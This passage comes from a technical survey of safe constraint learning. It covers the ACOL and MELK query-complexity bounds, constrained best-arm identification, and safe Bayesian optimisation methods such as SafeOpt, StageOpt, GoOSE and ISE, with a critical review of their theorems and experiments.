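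When options share features, the count again becomes a design problem. Any alternative weights $\theta'$ that would change the recommendation must move $x^*$ or a better option across the threshold. With a design $p$, $n$ queries and unit Gaussian noise, the average evidence against $\theta'$ is $\tfrac{n}{2}(\theta'-\theta)^\top A(p)(\theta'-\theta)$, and a learner with failure probability $\delta$ needs at least $\ln\frac{1}{2.4\delta}$ of it. The smallest change of weights that brings $x$ to the threshold makes the quadratic term equal to $(\theta^\top x-h)^2/(x^\top A(p)^{-1}x)$. The average number of queries is therefore at least

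$$2\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\max_{x:\,f(x)\ge f(x^*)}\frac{x^\top A(p)^{-1}x}{(\theta^\top x-h)^2}.$$

This is the same ratio of uncertainty to squared gap as for the full map, but the maximum covers only options at least as good as the optimum. The smallest value of this maximum over all designs $p$ is $\rho_f^*$, which is never larger than the $\rho^*$ of Mason and colleagues because the maximum covers fewer options.

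Finding the best safe option may not take many fewer samples than mapping the whole boundary. Suppose customers prefer higher refund limits, the candidates are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, and limits above 0.505 are unsafe. The best safe limit is 0.50, and the options that matter are 0.50 and above. If the learner treats the limits as unrelated and each one's gap is its distance from the cut-off, these options account for about 91% of the sum of $1/\text{gap}^2$. Knowing the reward saves only 9%, because the safe options with the highest rewards are closest to the boundary and so hardest to classify. I expect the same pattern wherever more useful options are less safe. The savings are large when the options that are hard to classify have low rewards.

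### How ACOL works

ACOL (Adaptive Constraint Learning), the algorithm of Lindner and colleagues, works in rounds, as MELK does. It keeps a set $U_t$ of undecided options, which at first contains all $K$ of them, and a certified safe set, which starts empty. In round $t$ it does the following:

1. It computes MELK's design for the undecided options. Call the largest $x^\top A(p)^{-1}x$ among them under that design $\rho_t$.
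2. It sets the length of the round to $N_t = 8\cdot 4^t\,\ln(K/\delta_t)\,\rho_t$ queries, plus a small allowance for rounding, where $\delta_t = \delta^2/t^2$. This is just enough to make every undecided option's confidence interval at most $2^{-t}$ wide. The $\delta_t$ shrink so that the failure probabilities of all rounds together stay within $\delta$.
3. It makes the queries and, like MELK, estimates $\theta$ from this round's answers alone.
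4. It removes options from the undecided set by three rules. The first two are the usual ones: an option joins the certified safe set if its whole interval lies above the threshold, and counts as unsafe if the interval lies below it. By the third, an option with a lower reward than the best certified one is irrelevant.
5. If the undecided set is empty, it stops and recommends the certified option with the highest reward. Otherwise it starts the next round.

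The important difference between ACOL and MELK, which came out a year earlier, is ACOL's rule about rewards, which can remove an option whose interval still contains the threshold. Once ACOL has certified the optimum, it removes every worse option, however small that option's gap.

Leaving out the rounding allowance, the theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$ ACOL returns the optimum after at most

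$$8\ln\!\left(\frac{K\bar t^{\,2}}{\delta^2}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{\bar t}\;\min_p\max_{x\in U_t}\frac{x^\top A(p)^{-1}x}{(\theta^\top x-h)^2}\;+\;\bar t$$

queries, where $\bar t$ is $\log_2(1/\text{smallest gap})$, rounded up. Each term has the same form as the lower bound, but the maximum covers the undecided options instead of the relevant ones. In the simplified version of the theorem, Lindner and colleagues replace $U_t$ with the full set of options, and the sum becomes $\bar t\rho^*$. That is the complexity of mapping the whole boundary, so the simplified bound doesn't show any saving from knowing the reward.

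In the example with 100 unrelated items, ACOL can't certify the tenth item until that item's interval is narrower than about 0.1, and until then it spreads its queries over all 100. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this takes about $100/0.1^2 = 10{,}000$ units, which is about half the 19,900 needed for a full map but ten times the 1,000 needed to work down the ranking.

In the worst case, both $\rho_f^*$ and $\rho^*$ equal $d/\text{gap}^2$, where $\text{gap}$ is the smallest gap of any option. For $\rho_f^*$, this happens when there are $d$ unrelated options with equal gaps and the only safe one has the lowest reward. The learner then must show that each of the others is unsafe, and knowing the reward doesn't help.

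### Irrelevant dimensions

One of the test problems has ten features and eleven options. Each of the first nine options has one unit of its own feature and nothing else. The last two have only the tenth feature, in amounts of 0.95 and 1.05. Only the tenth feature provides reward, but an option with more than 1 unit of it is unsafe. The best safe option is therefore the one with 0.95. It and the option with 1.05 are each 0.05 from the limit, while the other nine are safe by 1 unit and have no reward.

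A learner that queries only the last two options has one direction to measure, so the uncertainty term is 1 and the complexity is $1/0.05^2 = 400$. If it covers all ten directions equally, the term is 10 and the complexity is 4,000. ACOL starts by covering all ten but can classify the nine easy options after one round, and from then on it queries only the tenth direction. With unit noise and $\delta = 0.05$, it makes about 32,000 queries by the end of round four, when it can almost always stop. The lower bound is about 1,700 queries.

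However, this instance is a weak test of how much knowing the reward helps. The nine irrelevant options are so far from the threshold that classifying them takes almost no effort, and the complexity $\rho^*$ of mapping everything is only 409. The saving comes from concentrating on small gaps, which MELK also does. To isolate the effect of the reward, suppose the nine options had gaps of 0.01. The lower bound would still contain 400, while the complexity of mapping everything would rise to 90,400. ACOL's complexity would be roughly 4,000, because it would have to cover all ten directions until it certified the optimum, when it could drop the nine together.

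### The price of reacting to every answer

ACOL discards earlier answers at the end of each round and can't stop in the middle of one. In return it gets the narrower intervals for non-adaptive queries. For $K$ options and a list fixed in advance, the multiplier in front of $\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x}$ is $\sqrt{2\ln(2K/\delta)}$. If each query may depend on earlier answers, the standard multiplier is

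$$\|\theta\| + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta) + \ln\det A_n},\qquad A_n = I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top.$$

The extra factor of about $\sqrt d$ comes from the determinant. With ten features, 10,000 queries spread evenly over ten unit directions, $\|\theta\| = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the adaptive multiplier is about 9.7, compared with 3.5 for the fixed multiplier with eleven options. The number of queries grows with the square of the multiplier, so choosing queries adaptively takes nearly eight times as many as fixing them in advance.

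A better proof can't remove this difference in general. *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (Lattimore, 2023) shows that the wider interval is essentially the best possible in a continuous-time version of the problem, and experiments suggest that the same is true with separate queries. In the paper's construction, there are two equally likely cases: either all the weights are zero, or the first weight is 1 and the rest are random. The amount of the first feature in each query is chosen from past answers so that the predicted answer is exactly zero in both cases. The odds therefore stay at 50:50 however many answers come in, whereas a fixed list of equally varied queries would soon distinguish the two cases.

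Nobody would choose queries this way on purpose. The result shows that no narrower interval holds for every way of choosing queries, but a proof that accounts for how a particular algorithm chooses them could still give a narrower interval for that algorithm.

G-ACOL, the greedy version, uses the wider interval. It always queries the undecided option with the largest $x^\top A^{-1}x$, updates the estimate with all the data, applies the same three elimination rules and checks after every answer whether it can stop. It still returns the right option with probability at least $1-\delta$. But the extra $\sqrt d$ in the interval becomes a factor of about $d$ in the query bound, making that bound much weaker than ACOL's.

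How much a learner can gain by adapting its queries to earlier results depends on the set of options. Maiti, Xu and Jamieson (2026), in *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, studied the unconstrained problem of finding an option within $\varepsilon$ of the best, whatever the weights are. For several natural sets, including the hypercube and the ball, adaptive learners beat the best fixed list of queries by at most logarithmic factors. The gain is much larger for a set they constructed from $k$ separate groups, each a ball in its own $d$-dimensional space. Searching every group thoroughly takes on the order of $kd^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries. An adaptive learner first estimates only how good the best option in each group is, then searches the most promising group, for a total of about $(kd+d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ queries. With 100 groups of ten dimensions,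 and ignoring constants, that is $1{,}100/\varepsilon^2$ queries instead of $10{,}000/\varepsilon^2$.

These are worst-case results over all possible weights. They are consistent with the large savings in the examples above, where most gaps are wide and the learner can discover this.

### What the experiments found

Lindner and colleagues compared ACOL with uniform sampling, with a fixed design that covers all options, and with an oracle that uses the true constraint to choose its design. They tested the methods on the irrelevant-dimensions problem and on one with options drawn at random from a sphere and constraint weights set to the difference between the two closest options. They ran 30 random seeds with $\delta = 0.05$ and noise of standard deviation 0.05. Every method found the right option. ACOL came close to the oracle and needed fewer queries than the other methods with guarantees.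 Adding irrelevant features left ACOL's query count about the same but raised the counts for uniform sampling and the fixed design.

G-ACOL did worse than ACOL with the proven intervals but far better with hand-tuned ones. The researchers chose a multiplier after a little tuning on one problem and used it everywhere, which cut the number of queries by orders of magnitude without producing any wrong answers. Part of that improvement may have come about because the printed formulas suit noise of size 1, while the simulated noise was a twentieth of that. On the sphere problem, tuned G-ACOL did worse than an even simpler rule, which queries the undecided option with the highest reward. That rule resembles working down the ranking, but it didn't do consistently well on other problems.

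Another experiment measured how much a learner gains from being allowed to test unsafe options. The researchers adapted methods designed for live testing, which query only options already certified as safe. On most of the test problems, the resulting learner got stuck because its certified options gave it no information about the others, just as repeated tests of the first nine options in the irrelevant-dimensions problem reveal nothing about the tenth feature. The comparison therefore used a problem where the safe options are connected, with ten options spaced evenly from 0 to 1 and a safety limit at 0.25. The cautious learner finished there but needed many more queries than G-ACOL. The model has one unknown weight, and an answer at 1 gives about 20 times as much information about it as an answer at 0.22, the highest safe option.

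The most realistic test was a driving simulator. The learner had to choose a controller from a precomputed set, and the hidden constraint was a weighted sum of penalties for behaviors such as leaving the street, driving backwards, speeding and getting too close to other cars. Each query returned a random yes or no, with probabilities that depended linearly on the constraint value. ACOL was again the most efficient method with a guarantee, but it needed about 100,000 queries. Hand-tuned intervals reduced this to about 1,000. At 5.3 seconds per judgment, the pace of the human driving labels mentioned earlier, labelling would take about 147 hours for 100,000 queries and an hour and a half for 1,000.

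The tuned versions always returned the right controller when the multiplier was above a certain value. The researchers could identify that value because they knew the right controller, but a company would have to guess the multiplier. The experiment also used simulated labels that followed the linear model exactly, so the results don't show how ACOL performs with human labelers.

### Constraints and penalties

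Lindner and colleagues also used the driving simulator to compare two ways of reusing a learned constraint. A designer can impose it as a limit, or subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of the cost $c = -g$ from the reward as a penalty. The researchers tested both in the original scenario, in one where the car had to pull over to the right, and in one where three vehicles blocked the road. The same limit worked in all three without tuning, but the penalty needed a different $\lambda$ each time. With the $\lambda$ from the original scenario, the penalty was too strong for the car to pull over, and on the blocked road the car tried to drive through the other vehicles to keep up its speed.

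Even with the smallest $\lambda$ that gave a safe controller, that controller earned less reward than the one found with the limit. This can happen if, for example, the cost may be at most 1 and there are three controllers, with reward 0 and cost 0, reward 5 and cost 0.9, and reward 10 and cost 1.5. The limit selects the second. A penalty selects the third if $\lambda$ is below 6.7 and the first if it is above, and no value of $\lambda$ selects the second.

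The comparison used the true constraint weights, so it shows that limits transfer well once they are known, but errors in learned weights would also transfer. Later work supports transfer with learned constraints. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) inferred cost functions from demonstrations and reused them for other types of agents with different rewards. However, the resulting agents often fell short of the experts, and the benchmark constraints were mostly about location. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) also transferred constraints to new tasks and environments, with a safety guarantee that assumes all the demonstrations are safe. Neither method requires anyone to answer queries. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) learns actively by requesting demonstrations where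 the model is uncertain. It recovered nonlinear constraints from a small number of demonstrations, in simulation and on robot hardware.

### When the reward is unknown as well

Several later papers drop the assumption of a known reward. Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, consider unrelated options with separate tests for performance and for each of several constraints, as in drug development, where potency, toxicity and solubility have their own experiments. What the learner has to establish depends on the option:

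- If an option performs better than the optimum but is unsafe, only a safety test can rule it out. One violated constraint is enough, so the difficulty is $1/\text{gap}^2$ for the worst violation.
- If it performs worse and is safe, only a performance comparison can rule it out.
- If it performs worse and is also unsafe, either will do, and the easier one sets the difficulty.
- The optimum has to pass every safety test and also beat the next-best safe option.

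Suppose an option's performance is 0.02 below the optimum and it violates a constraint by 0.3. Ruling it out takes $1/0.02^2 = 2{,}500$ units on performance but only 11 on safety, so a learner that looks for the best performer first wastes queries on it. A learner that finds all the safe options first wastes queries on options with the two numbers swapped. Cai and Kandasamy prove that any correct algorithm needs at least $2\ln\frac{1}{2.4\delta}$ queries, on average, per unit of total difficulty, and that their algorithm matches this as $\delta$ goes to zero. If the rewards are known, the performance terms disappear and the total is exactly $\rho_f^*$ for unrelated options. *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2025) also improves on the two-stage approach in a problem with several objectives, where the learner looks for all the safe options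 that no other safe option beats on every objective.

*Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) applies similar ideas to choosing a prompt for a language model. It measures how easy a prompt is to rule out by taking the larger of its constraint violation and its performance shortfall, capped at the best prompt's safety margin. If the best prompt clears the threshold by only 0.01, every prompt counts as a hard case. In Cai and Kandasamy's analysis, by contrast, a narrow margin makes only the optimum harder.

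The original theory also covers only one linear constraint. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2024) allows several, with unknown rewards, and lets the answer be a mixture, such as one configuration for 70% of requests and another for 30%. It builds on *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Carlsson, Basu and colleagues, 2023), which solved the version with known constraints. Mixtures make the problem sensitive to small changes in the constraints. In one example with three options, changing a constraint by 0.005 moves the optimum and raises the complexity to around 40,000. Das and Basu therefore require only a safe mixture whose reward is within a tolerance of the best.

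LATS and LAGEX both have proven bounds on the number of samples they need. The bound for LATS is $1+s$ times the bound for known constraints, where $s$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest safety margin at the optimum. This factor grows without limit as the best mixture approaches a constraint, and the best mixture often lies on one. The bound for LAGEX doesn't have this factor, and LAGEX also needed the fewest samples in the paper's experiments with unknown constraints. Both bounds describe the limit as $\delta$ goes to zero, so they are of little use for predicting the number of samples needed at $\delta = 0.05$.

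A company with a fixed labelling budget needs to know how fast the error probability falls as the budget grows. For linear rewards and a linear constraint, both unknown, Bian and Tan (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, give an algorithm whose error probability falls like $e^{-\Gamma T}$ after $T$ queries, with the best possible $\Gamma$. *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (2026) calls its algorithm optimal in the weaker sense, common in this literature, that the exponent is right up to a constant factor. If that factor is ten, the company may need ten times as many labels for the same error probability. As in the thresholding bandit problem, even Bian and Tan's result doesn't let the company calculate its failure probability in advance.

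All of this work assumes that the learner can observe reward and safety separately. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that real preference data usually reflect an unknown mixture of objectives. When people say only which of two behaviours they prefer, the learner can't tell whether they rejected the other because it was less useful or because it was unsafe. The learner then can't check options in order of reward, and has no basis for discarding an option before determining whether it is safe.

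## How can a safe set be enlarged without testing anything unsafe?

The learners in the last two sections could query unsafe options, and often learned most from them. In live testing, every query has to be safe, so the learner may query only options it has already certified as safe. It starts from the seed set and uses its measurements there to certify nearby options, which it may query in turn.

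Most methods for this problem build on SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015. In its original form, a single unknown function $g$ is both the constraint and the quantity to maximise. For example, a physician might look for the stimulation pattern that produces the strongest muscle response, without ever using one whose response falls below a set level.

### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt needs a finite list of options, a seed set $S_0$, the threshold $h$, a GP model and a Lipschitz constant $L$. Like LSE, it keeps for each option the intersection of all confidence intervals so far, with ends $\ell_t(x)$ and $u_t(x)$. In each round it does the following:

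1. It enlarges the certified set $S_t$. An option $x'$ joins if some certified option $x$ satisfies $\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between them.
2. It lists the possible expanders. These are the certified options for which $u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$ for at least one uncertified $x'$. If $g(x)$ is as high as the data allow, then measuring $x$ precisely would certify $x'$.
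3. It lists the possible maximisers, which are the certified options whose upper bound is at least as high as the largest lower bound in $S_t$. Any of them could still be the best certified option.
4. It queries the option with the widest interval among the expanders and maximisers.

In an example with refund limits spaced 0.01 apart, $h = 0$ and $L = 2$, the company already knows that every limit up to 0.30 is safe. After a few queries, the confidence interval for $g$ at 0.30 is $[0.5, 0.9]$. Since $g$ can fall by at most 2 per unit, it can't drop below zero within a distance of $0.5/2 = 0.25$, so SafeOpt certifies every limit up to 0.55. If the true value at 0.30 were 0.9, the same calculation would certify limits up to 0.75, so 0.30 is a possible expander.

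Now suppose the interval at 0.50 is $[0.1, 0.8]$. The limit 0.50 could then certify others up to 0.90, and it could also turn out better than 0.30. SafeOpt queries 0.50 because its interval is 0.7 wide, compared with 0.4 at 0.30. If the results raise the lower bound at 0.50 to 0.4, the certified set grows to 0.70. If they lower the upper bound to 0.11, 0.50 can't certify even the next limit on the list, 0.56, and is no longer an expander. SafeOpt ignores a limit of 0.20 with an upper bound of 0.45, however wide its interval, because that limit can't be better than 0.30 or certify anything new.

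A variant of SafeOpt also certifies an option as safe when the option's own GP interval lies above the threshold, $\ell_t(x') \ge h$. This makes SafeOpt less sensitive to the Lipschitz constant $L$, and Sui and colleagues note that in practice a learner can rely on the intervals alone. Many later experiments use only the intervals because few users know $L$.

### How far the certified set can grow

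Even a perfect learner of this kind can't certify every safe option. Suppose it can measure each option in a set $S$ to within $\varepsilon$. It can then extend $S$ to

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{x : g(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h \text{ for some } x' \in S\}.$$

Repeating this step from the seed set $S_0$ until the set stops changing gives the reachable set, $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. SafeOpt aims for the option with the highest value in this set, $g^*_\varepsilon$.

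The reachable set usually stops short of the boundary. To move from one refund limit to the next, 0.01 away, the learner needs $g(x') \ge \varepsilon + 0.02$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, growth ends once $g$ falls below 0.07, and the safe limits beyond that point stay uncertified. If the company cautiously sets $L = 20$, the same step needs $g(x') \ge 0.25$, so growth ends much sooner. An $L$ that is too small is worse, because SafeOpt may then certify unsafe options.

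The learner may also miss far better options on the other side of an unsafe region. Suppose the options below 0.6 are safe, those from 0.6 to 0.7 are unsafe, and those from 0.7 to 0.8 are safe again and better than all the rest. Suppose also that a second constraint function is identical below 0.6 but makes everything above 0.6 unsafe, and that both functions satisfy the learner's assumptions. Queries below 0.6 give the same results under both functions, apart from noise, so no number of them can show which function is the true one. Since 0.75 is unsafe under the second function, a learner guaranteed to be safe under both can never try it, and therefore can't be guaranteed to find the global optimum.

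Sukhija, Turchetta and Lindner (2023) give an example in which safe robot controllers form two separate regions, and SafeOpt can't find the global optimum if it starts in the wrong one. A seed in each region would solve the problem, but someone has to know the second seed is safe without relying on the learner's queries.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and an RKHS norm of at most $B$, that the noise is bounded, and that the seed options really are safe. With probability at least $1-\delta$, two things then hold together. Every query SafeOpt ever makes is safe, and from round $t^*$ onwards, the certified option with the highest lower bound has a value of at least $g^*_\varepsilon - \varepsilon$. Here $t^*$ is the smallest whole number for which

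$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{8}{\ln(1+1/\lambda)}\cdot\frac{|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

As in the bound for LSE, the number of rounds grows with the interval multiplier $\beta$, the information gain $\gamma$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the factor with $\lambda$ accounts for the noise. Unlike the LSE bound, this one also includes $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$, the number of options a learner could reach with perfect measurements, because the certified set might grow by only one option at a time.

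This last factor makes the bound enormous. On a grid of 50 by 50 options, all reachable, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about 834,000. Even with $\beta = 3$ (far less than the proof requires) and $\gamma = 10$, $t^*$ would be about 75 million. For the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the bound for LSE, which allows unsafe queries, is about 10,000 times smaller. Requiring safety probably multiplies the number of measurements by much less than this, since a single expansion often certifies many options at once and earlier measurements remain useful. But the theorem establishes that the search ends, which isn't obvious for a learner restricted to safe queries.

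The proof begins with the event that all the intervals contain the true values at all times, which has probability at least $1-\delta$. Safety follows by induction. If a safe option $x$ certifies $x'$, then

$$g(x') \ge g(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

so $x'$ is safe too.

SafeOpt keeps enlarging the certified set until no uncertified option is within reach, where $x'$ is within reach if some certified $x$ satisfies $g(x) - \varepsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. While the certified set stays the same, the lists of expanders and maximisers can only shrink, and by the same information-gain argument as for LSE, the widest interval on them eventually drops below $\varepsilon$. If such an $x'$ is still uncertified at that point, then $x$ is on the list of expanders because $u_t(x) \ge g(x)$, and its interval is narrower than $\varepsilon$. Its lower bound is therefore above $g(x)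 - \varepsilon$, which is enough to certify $x'$.

Each expansion adds at least one option, and the certified set never extends past $\bar R_0(S_0)$, so there can be at most $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ expansions. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for a final period in which SafeOpt finds the best certified option. That option is always a possible maximiser, because its upper bound is at least its true value and no other option's lower bound can exceed that value. Once its interval is narrower than $\varepsilon$, its lower bound is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. SafeOpt recommends the option with the highest lower bound, so the recommendation is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best certified option.

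### The experiments of 2015

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two simpler rules. GP-UCB, from Srinivas and colleagues, queries the option with the highest upper bound and ignores the safety threshold. Safe-UCB queries the certified option with the highest upper bound, so it never queries an option just to expand the certified set.

The first test used 100 random functions drawn from a GP on a 50 by 50 grid, with 100 random safe starting points per function and 100 queries per run. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB were very unlikely to query anything below the threshold, while some of GP-UCB's queries were unsafe. SafeOpt found better options than Safe-UCB on average, because Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck by skipping certified options with low values near the boundary, even where they were the only way to a better region. GP-UCB found the best options because it could cross unsafe regions. The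 model in this test was exactly right, and the researchers estimated $L$ from functions drawn from the same GP.

The second test used the MovieLens dataset of ratings that 943 people gave to 1,682 films. The researchers learned 20 features for each film from one group of users, then had each method recommend films to new users. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the user rated the film below the average of all ratings. GP-UCB made an unsafe recommendation much sooner than SafeOpt and Safe-UCB, which made them very rarely. SafeOpt explored slightly more films than Safe-UCB. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was unsafe.

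The third test used recordings of muscle activity from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal-cord injuries, covering 126 electrode configurations. GP-UCB again soon chose an unsafe configuration, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set.

The tests on random functions were simulations, and the other two replayed existing data, so no rat received a painful stimulation because of SafeOpt's choices. Replay also limits a method to choices already in the data. The film test included only films the user had already rated, which probably left out many that the user would have disliked. In the rat test, the researchers fitted the kernel to the 351 stimulations, apparently the same data that the methods then searched, which gave the learner a better model than it would have with a new patient.

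### Expanding first and optimising afterwards

Safety and performance often differ; a robot's shortest path, for example, may pass close to an obstacle. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, therefore extended SafeOpt to a separate reward $f$ and any number of constraints. Their algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, first appeared in 2016 and has guarantees similar to SafeOpt's. They used it to tune a quadrotor's control software in real flights.

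However, SafeOpt's rule of querying wherever the interval is widest is awkward when there are several unknown functions. A gripper's force and temperature have different units, so comparing the widths of their intervals makes little sense. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang et al., 2018) avoids the comparison by splitting the search into two stages. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first queries only expanders, choosing the one whose safety is most uncertain. When the certified set stops growing or the expanders' intervals are narrow enough, it switches to an ordinary optimiser such as GP-UCB, restricted to certified options. In a clinic, the first stage could consist only of questions about comfort.

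The theorem for StageOpt's first stage shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every query in that stage is safe and the certified set covers the reachable set after a number of queries with the same form as SafeOpt's $t^*$, including the factor $|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1$. The theorem for the second stage bounds the number of further queries needed to find a nearly optimal option. The total is not obviously smaller than SafeOpt's bound, so evidence that StageOpt is faster has to come from experiments.

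In experiments, StageOpt improved modestly on SafeOpt. Sui and colleagues ran both algorithms for 100 queries on 30 random combinations of functions, with ten safe starting points each, on a 25 by 25 grid. StageOpt's certified set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt found good options sooner, but the paper shows the difference only in plots and gives no overall figure for the improvement. In a simple case with one constraint, the two performed similarly. The safety functions in these tests varied only a tenth as much as the reward. A rule that compares raw interval widths would tend to use its queries to learn about the reward, so the tests may have favored StageOpt.

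StageOpt was also tested live on one tetraplegic patient in 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. The algorithm chose patterns for an implant with 32 electrodes and measured benefit by the patient's preferences. It never chose an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns were clearly better than the physicians' best choice.

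This is much stronger evidence than a replayed dataset, but it comes from one patient and has no comparison group. The model assumes that the patient's response to stimulation stays the same. If the patient was recovering during those ten weeks, some of the improvement may not be due to the algorithm. Even if the 564 trials were independent, zero safety violations would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to about 0.5%.

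### Expanding only towards a goal

StageOpt certifies everything it can before it starts optimising, which may be wasteful. If the best refund limit is 0.20, the company gains nothing by finding out whether 0.56 is safe. The waste is worse in two dimensions, where the edge of the certified set is a curve and the goal may lie in only one direction.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, address this with GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), which works as an add-on to an existing optimiser that knows nothing about safety. It keeps two sets. One is the certified set, and the other is a larger, optimistic set of all options that might still prove safe and reachable. The optimiser proposes an option from the optimistic set, and what happens next depends on its status:

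- If the option is already certified, GoOSE lets the optimiser test it.
- If it isn't, GoOSE queries certified options that could help to certify it, or to certify stepping stones on the way.
- If the new data show that the option is out of reach, GoOSE removes it from the optimistic set and the optimiser proposes another.

ACOL saves queries in a similar way when it drops options whose rewards are too low to matter.

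GoOSE's theorem guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that every query is safe. It also bounds the number of safety queries by a $t^*$ of the same form as before, no matter how GoOSE prioritises the stepping stones. A corollary guarantees that the optimiser ends up testing the same options as if it had started with a fixed safe set that includes everything reachable at accuracy $\varepsilon$, so the optimiser's own guarantees still apply within that set. The worst case is no better than StageOpt's, because the optimiser may propose options all along the boundary.

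Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE, with GP-UCB as the optimiser, on 40 random functions in one dimension and ten in two dimensions. It approached the best reachable option faster than both SafeOpt and StageOpt, especially in two dimensions, but again the researchers show the saving only in plots. The figures they do state, such as 2.5 times fewer samples on simulated maps, compare GoOSE with SafeMDP, a method for agents that have to travel to the points they test.

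In the comparison with SafeOpt, the reward and the constraint were the same function, so the best option was the one farthest above the threshold. Knowing exactly where the boundary lies is then of little use except for reaching that option, which makes this close to the ideal case for GoOSE. But if customers prefer higher refund limits, the best safe limit is at the boundary, and in one dimension GoOSE would have to explore almost as much as StageOpt. In more dimensions, it could still skip the parts of the boundary where the reward is low.

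### Choosing queries by what they reveal about safety

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE all choose the option whose value is most uncertain from some list of useful candidates. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, instead measure directly how much a query would reveal about whether other options are safe. Their method, ISE, doesn't need a grid or a Lipschitz constant. It certifies an option when the option's GP interval lies above the threshold, and it chooses the next query by solving

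$$\max_{x \in S_t}\;\max_{z}\; I_t\big(y_x;\, \mathbb{1}[g(z)\ge h]\big).$$

Here $y_x$ is the answer to a query at $x$, and $I_t$ is the mutual information, the average amount by which that answer reduces the uncertainty about whether $z$ is safe. The query $x$ has to be a certified option, but $z$ can be anywhere.

ISE uses entropy to measure uncertainty about whether an option is safe. An option with a 50% chance of being safe has an entropy of one bit, and an option with a 99% chance has only 0.08 bits. Suppose $z$ has a 50% chance of being safe, the model's variance at $x$ is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. Under Bottero and colleagues' approximation, a query at $x$ removes about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about $z$'s safety on average if the model's correlation between $g(x)$ and $g(z)$ is 0.9, but only 0.11 bits if it is 0.5. ISE therefore tends to query near the edge of the certified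 set without a separate list of expanders. It also accounts for noise, since a noisier observation removes less uncertainty.

As usual, all queries are safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the intervals are valid. The 2022 paper's progress guarantee is much weaker than SafeOpt's. If the certified set stops growing, the model's variance inside it eventually falls below any chosen level, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the set reaches any particular size. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) provides such a guarantee. It defines the reachable set as everything that any GP with valid intervals would eventually certify when its uncertainty over the certified set is at most $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, ISE certifies all of the reachable set after a finite number of queries. However, the proof requires a finite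 list of options, so the full guarantee depends on a grid that the algorithm itself doesn't need.

The bounds are also too large to be of practical use. A query gives exponentially little information about safety when an option is far above the threshold, so the proof has to allow for an extremely long wait before ISE queries such options. If predicted values may lie up to 1 above the threshold and the noise variance is 0.1, the 2022 formula requires more than $10^{21}$ times the information gain to bring the standard deviation down to 0.1 everywhere in the certified set. The 2024 bound multiplies a similar quantity by the number of safe options. SafeOpt's bound is also large, but it grows only like $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from the changes in $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

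On 100 random two-dimensional functions, ISE certified at least as much of the space in 100 queries as StageOpt did with any tested value of $L$. The size of ISE's advantage depended on $L$, which strongly affected StageOpt's results. If $L$ is too small, StageOpt treats nearly every option as an expander and wastes queries in obviously safe regions, and if $L$ is too large, it may find no expanders near the threshold and stop.

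But ISE was only about as efficient as a simpler rule from Berkenkamp and colleagues, which uses the GP to work out which options are expanders. Much of ISE's advantage over StageOpt therefore seems to come from dropping $L$, which doesn't require information theory. The 2024 paper compares ISE-BO, a version that also optimises, with a version of SafeOpt that uses GP intervals to certify options. The two did about equally well on 50 random pairs of functions. The information measure helped more when some regions were noisier than others. In such a test, ISE found better options than StageOpt-like rules, which ignore noise when choosing a query and got stuck closer to the starting point.

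### Tuning antennas

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) uses data from similar antennas to get a better starting point for tuning the tilt and beamwidth of mobile-phone antennas. A bad setting can leave users without coverage, and in a live network each new setting may take a day to evaluate. The algorithm, CoSBO, finds another antenna that has behaved similarly, copies ten of its data points into the new antenna's model, and then runs SafeOpt-MC as usual. The model treats the copied points as less reliable than the new antenna's own measurements, and more so when the two antennas are less alike.

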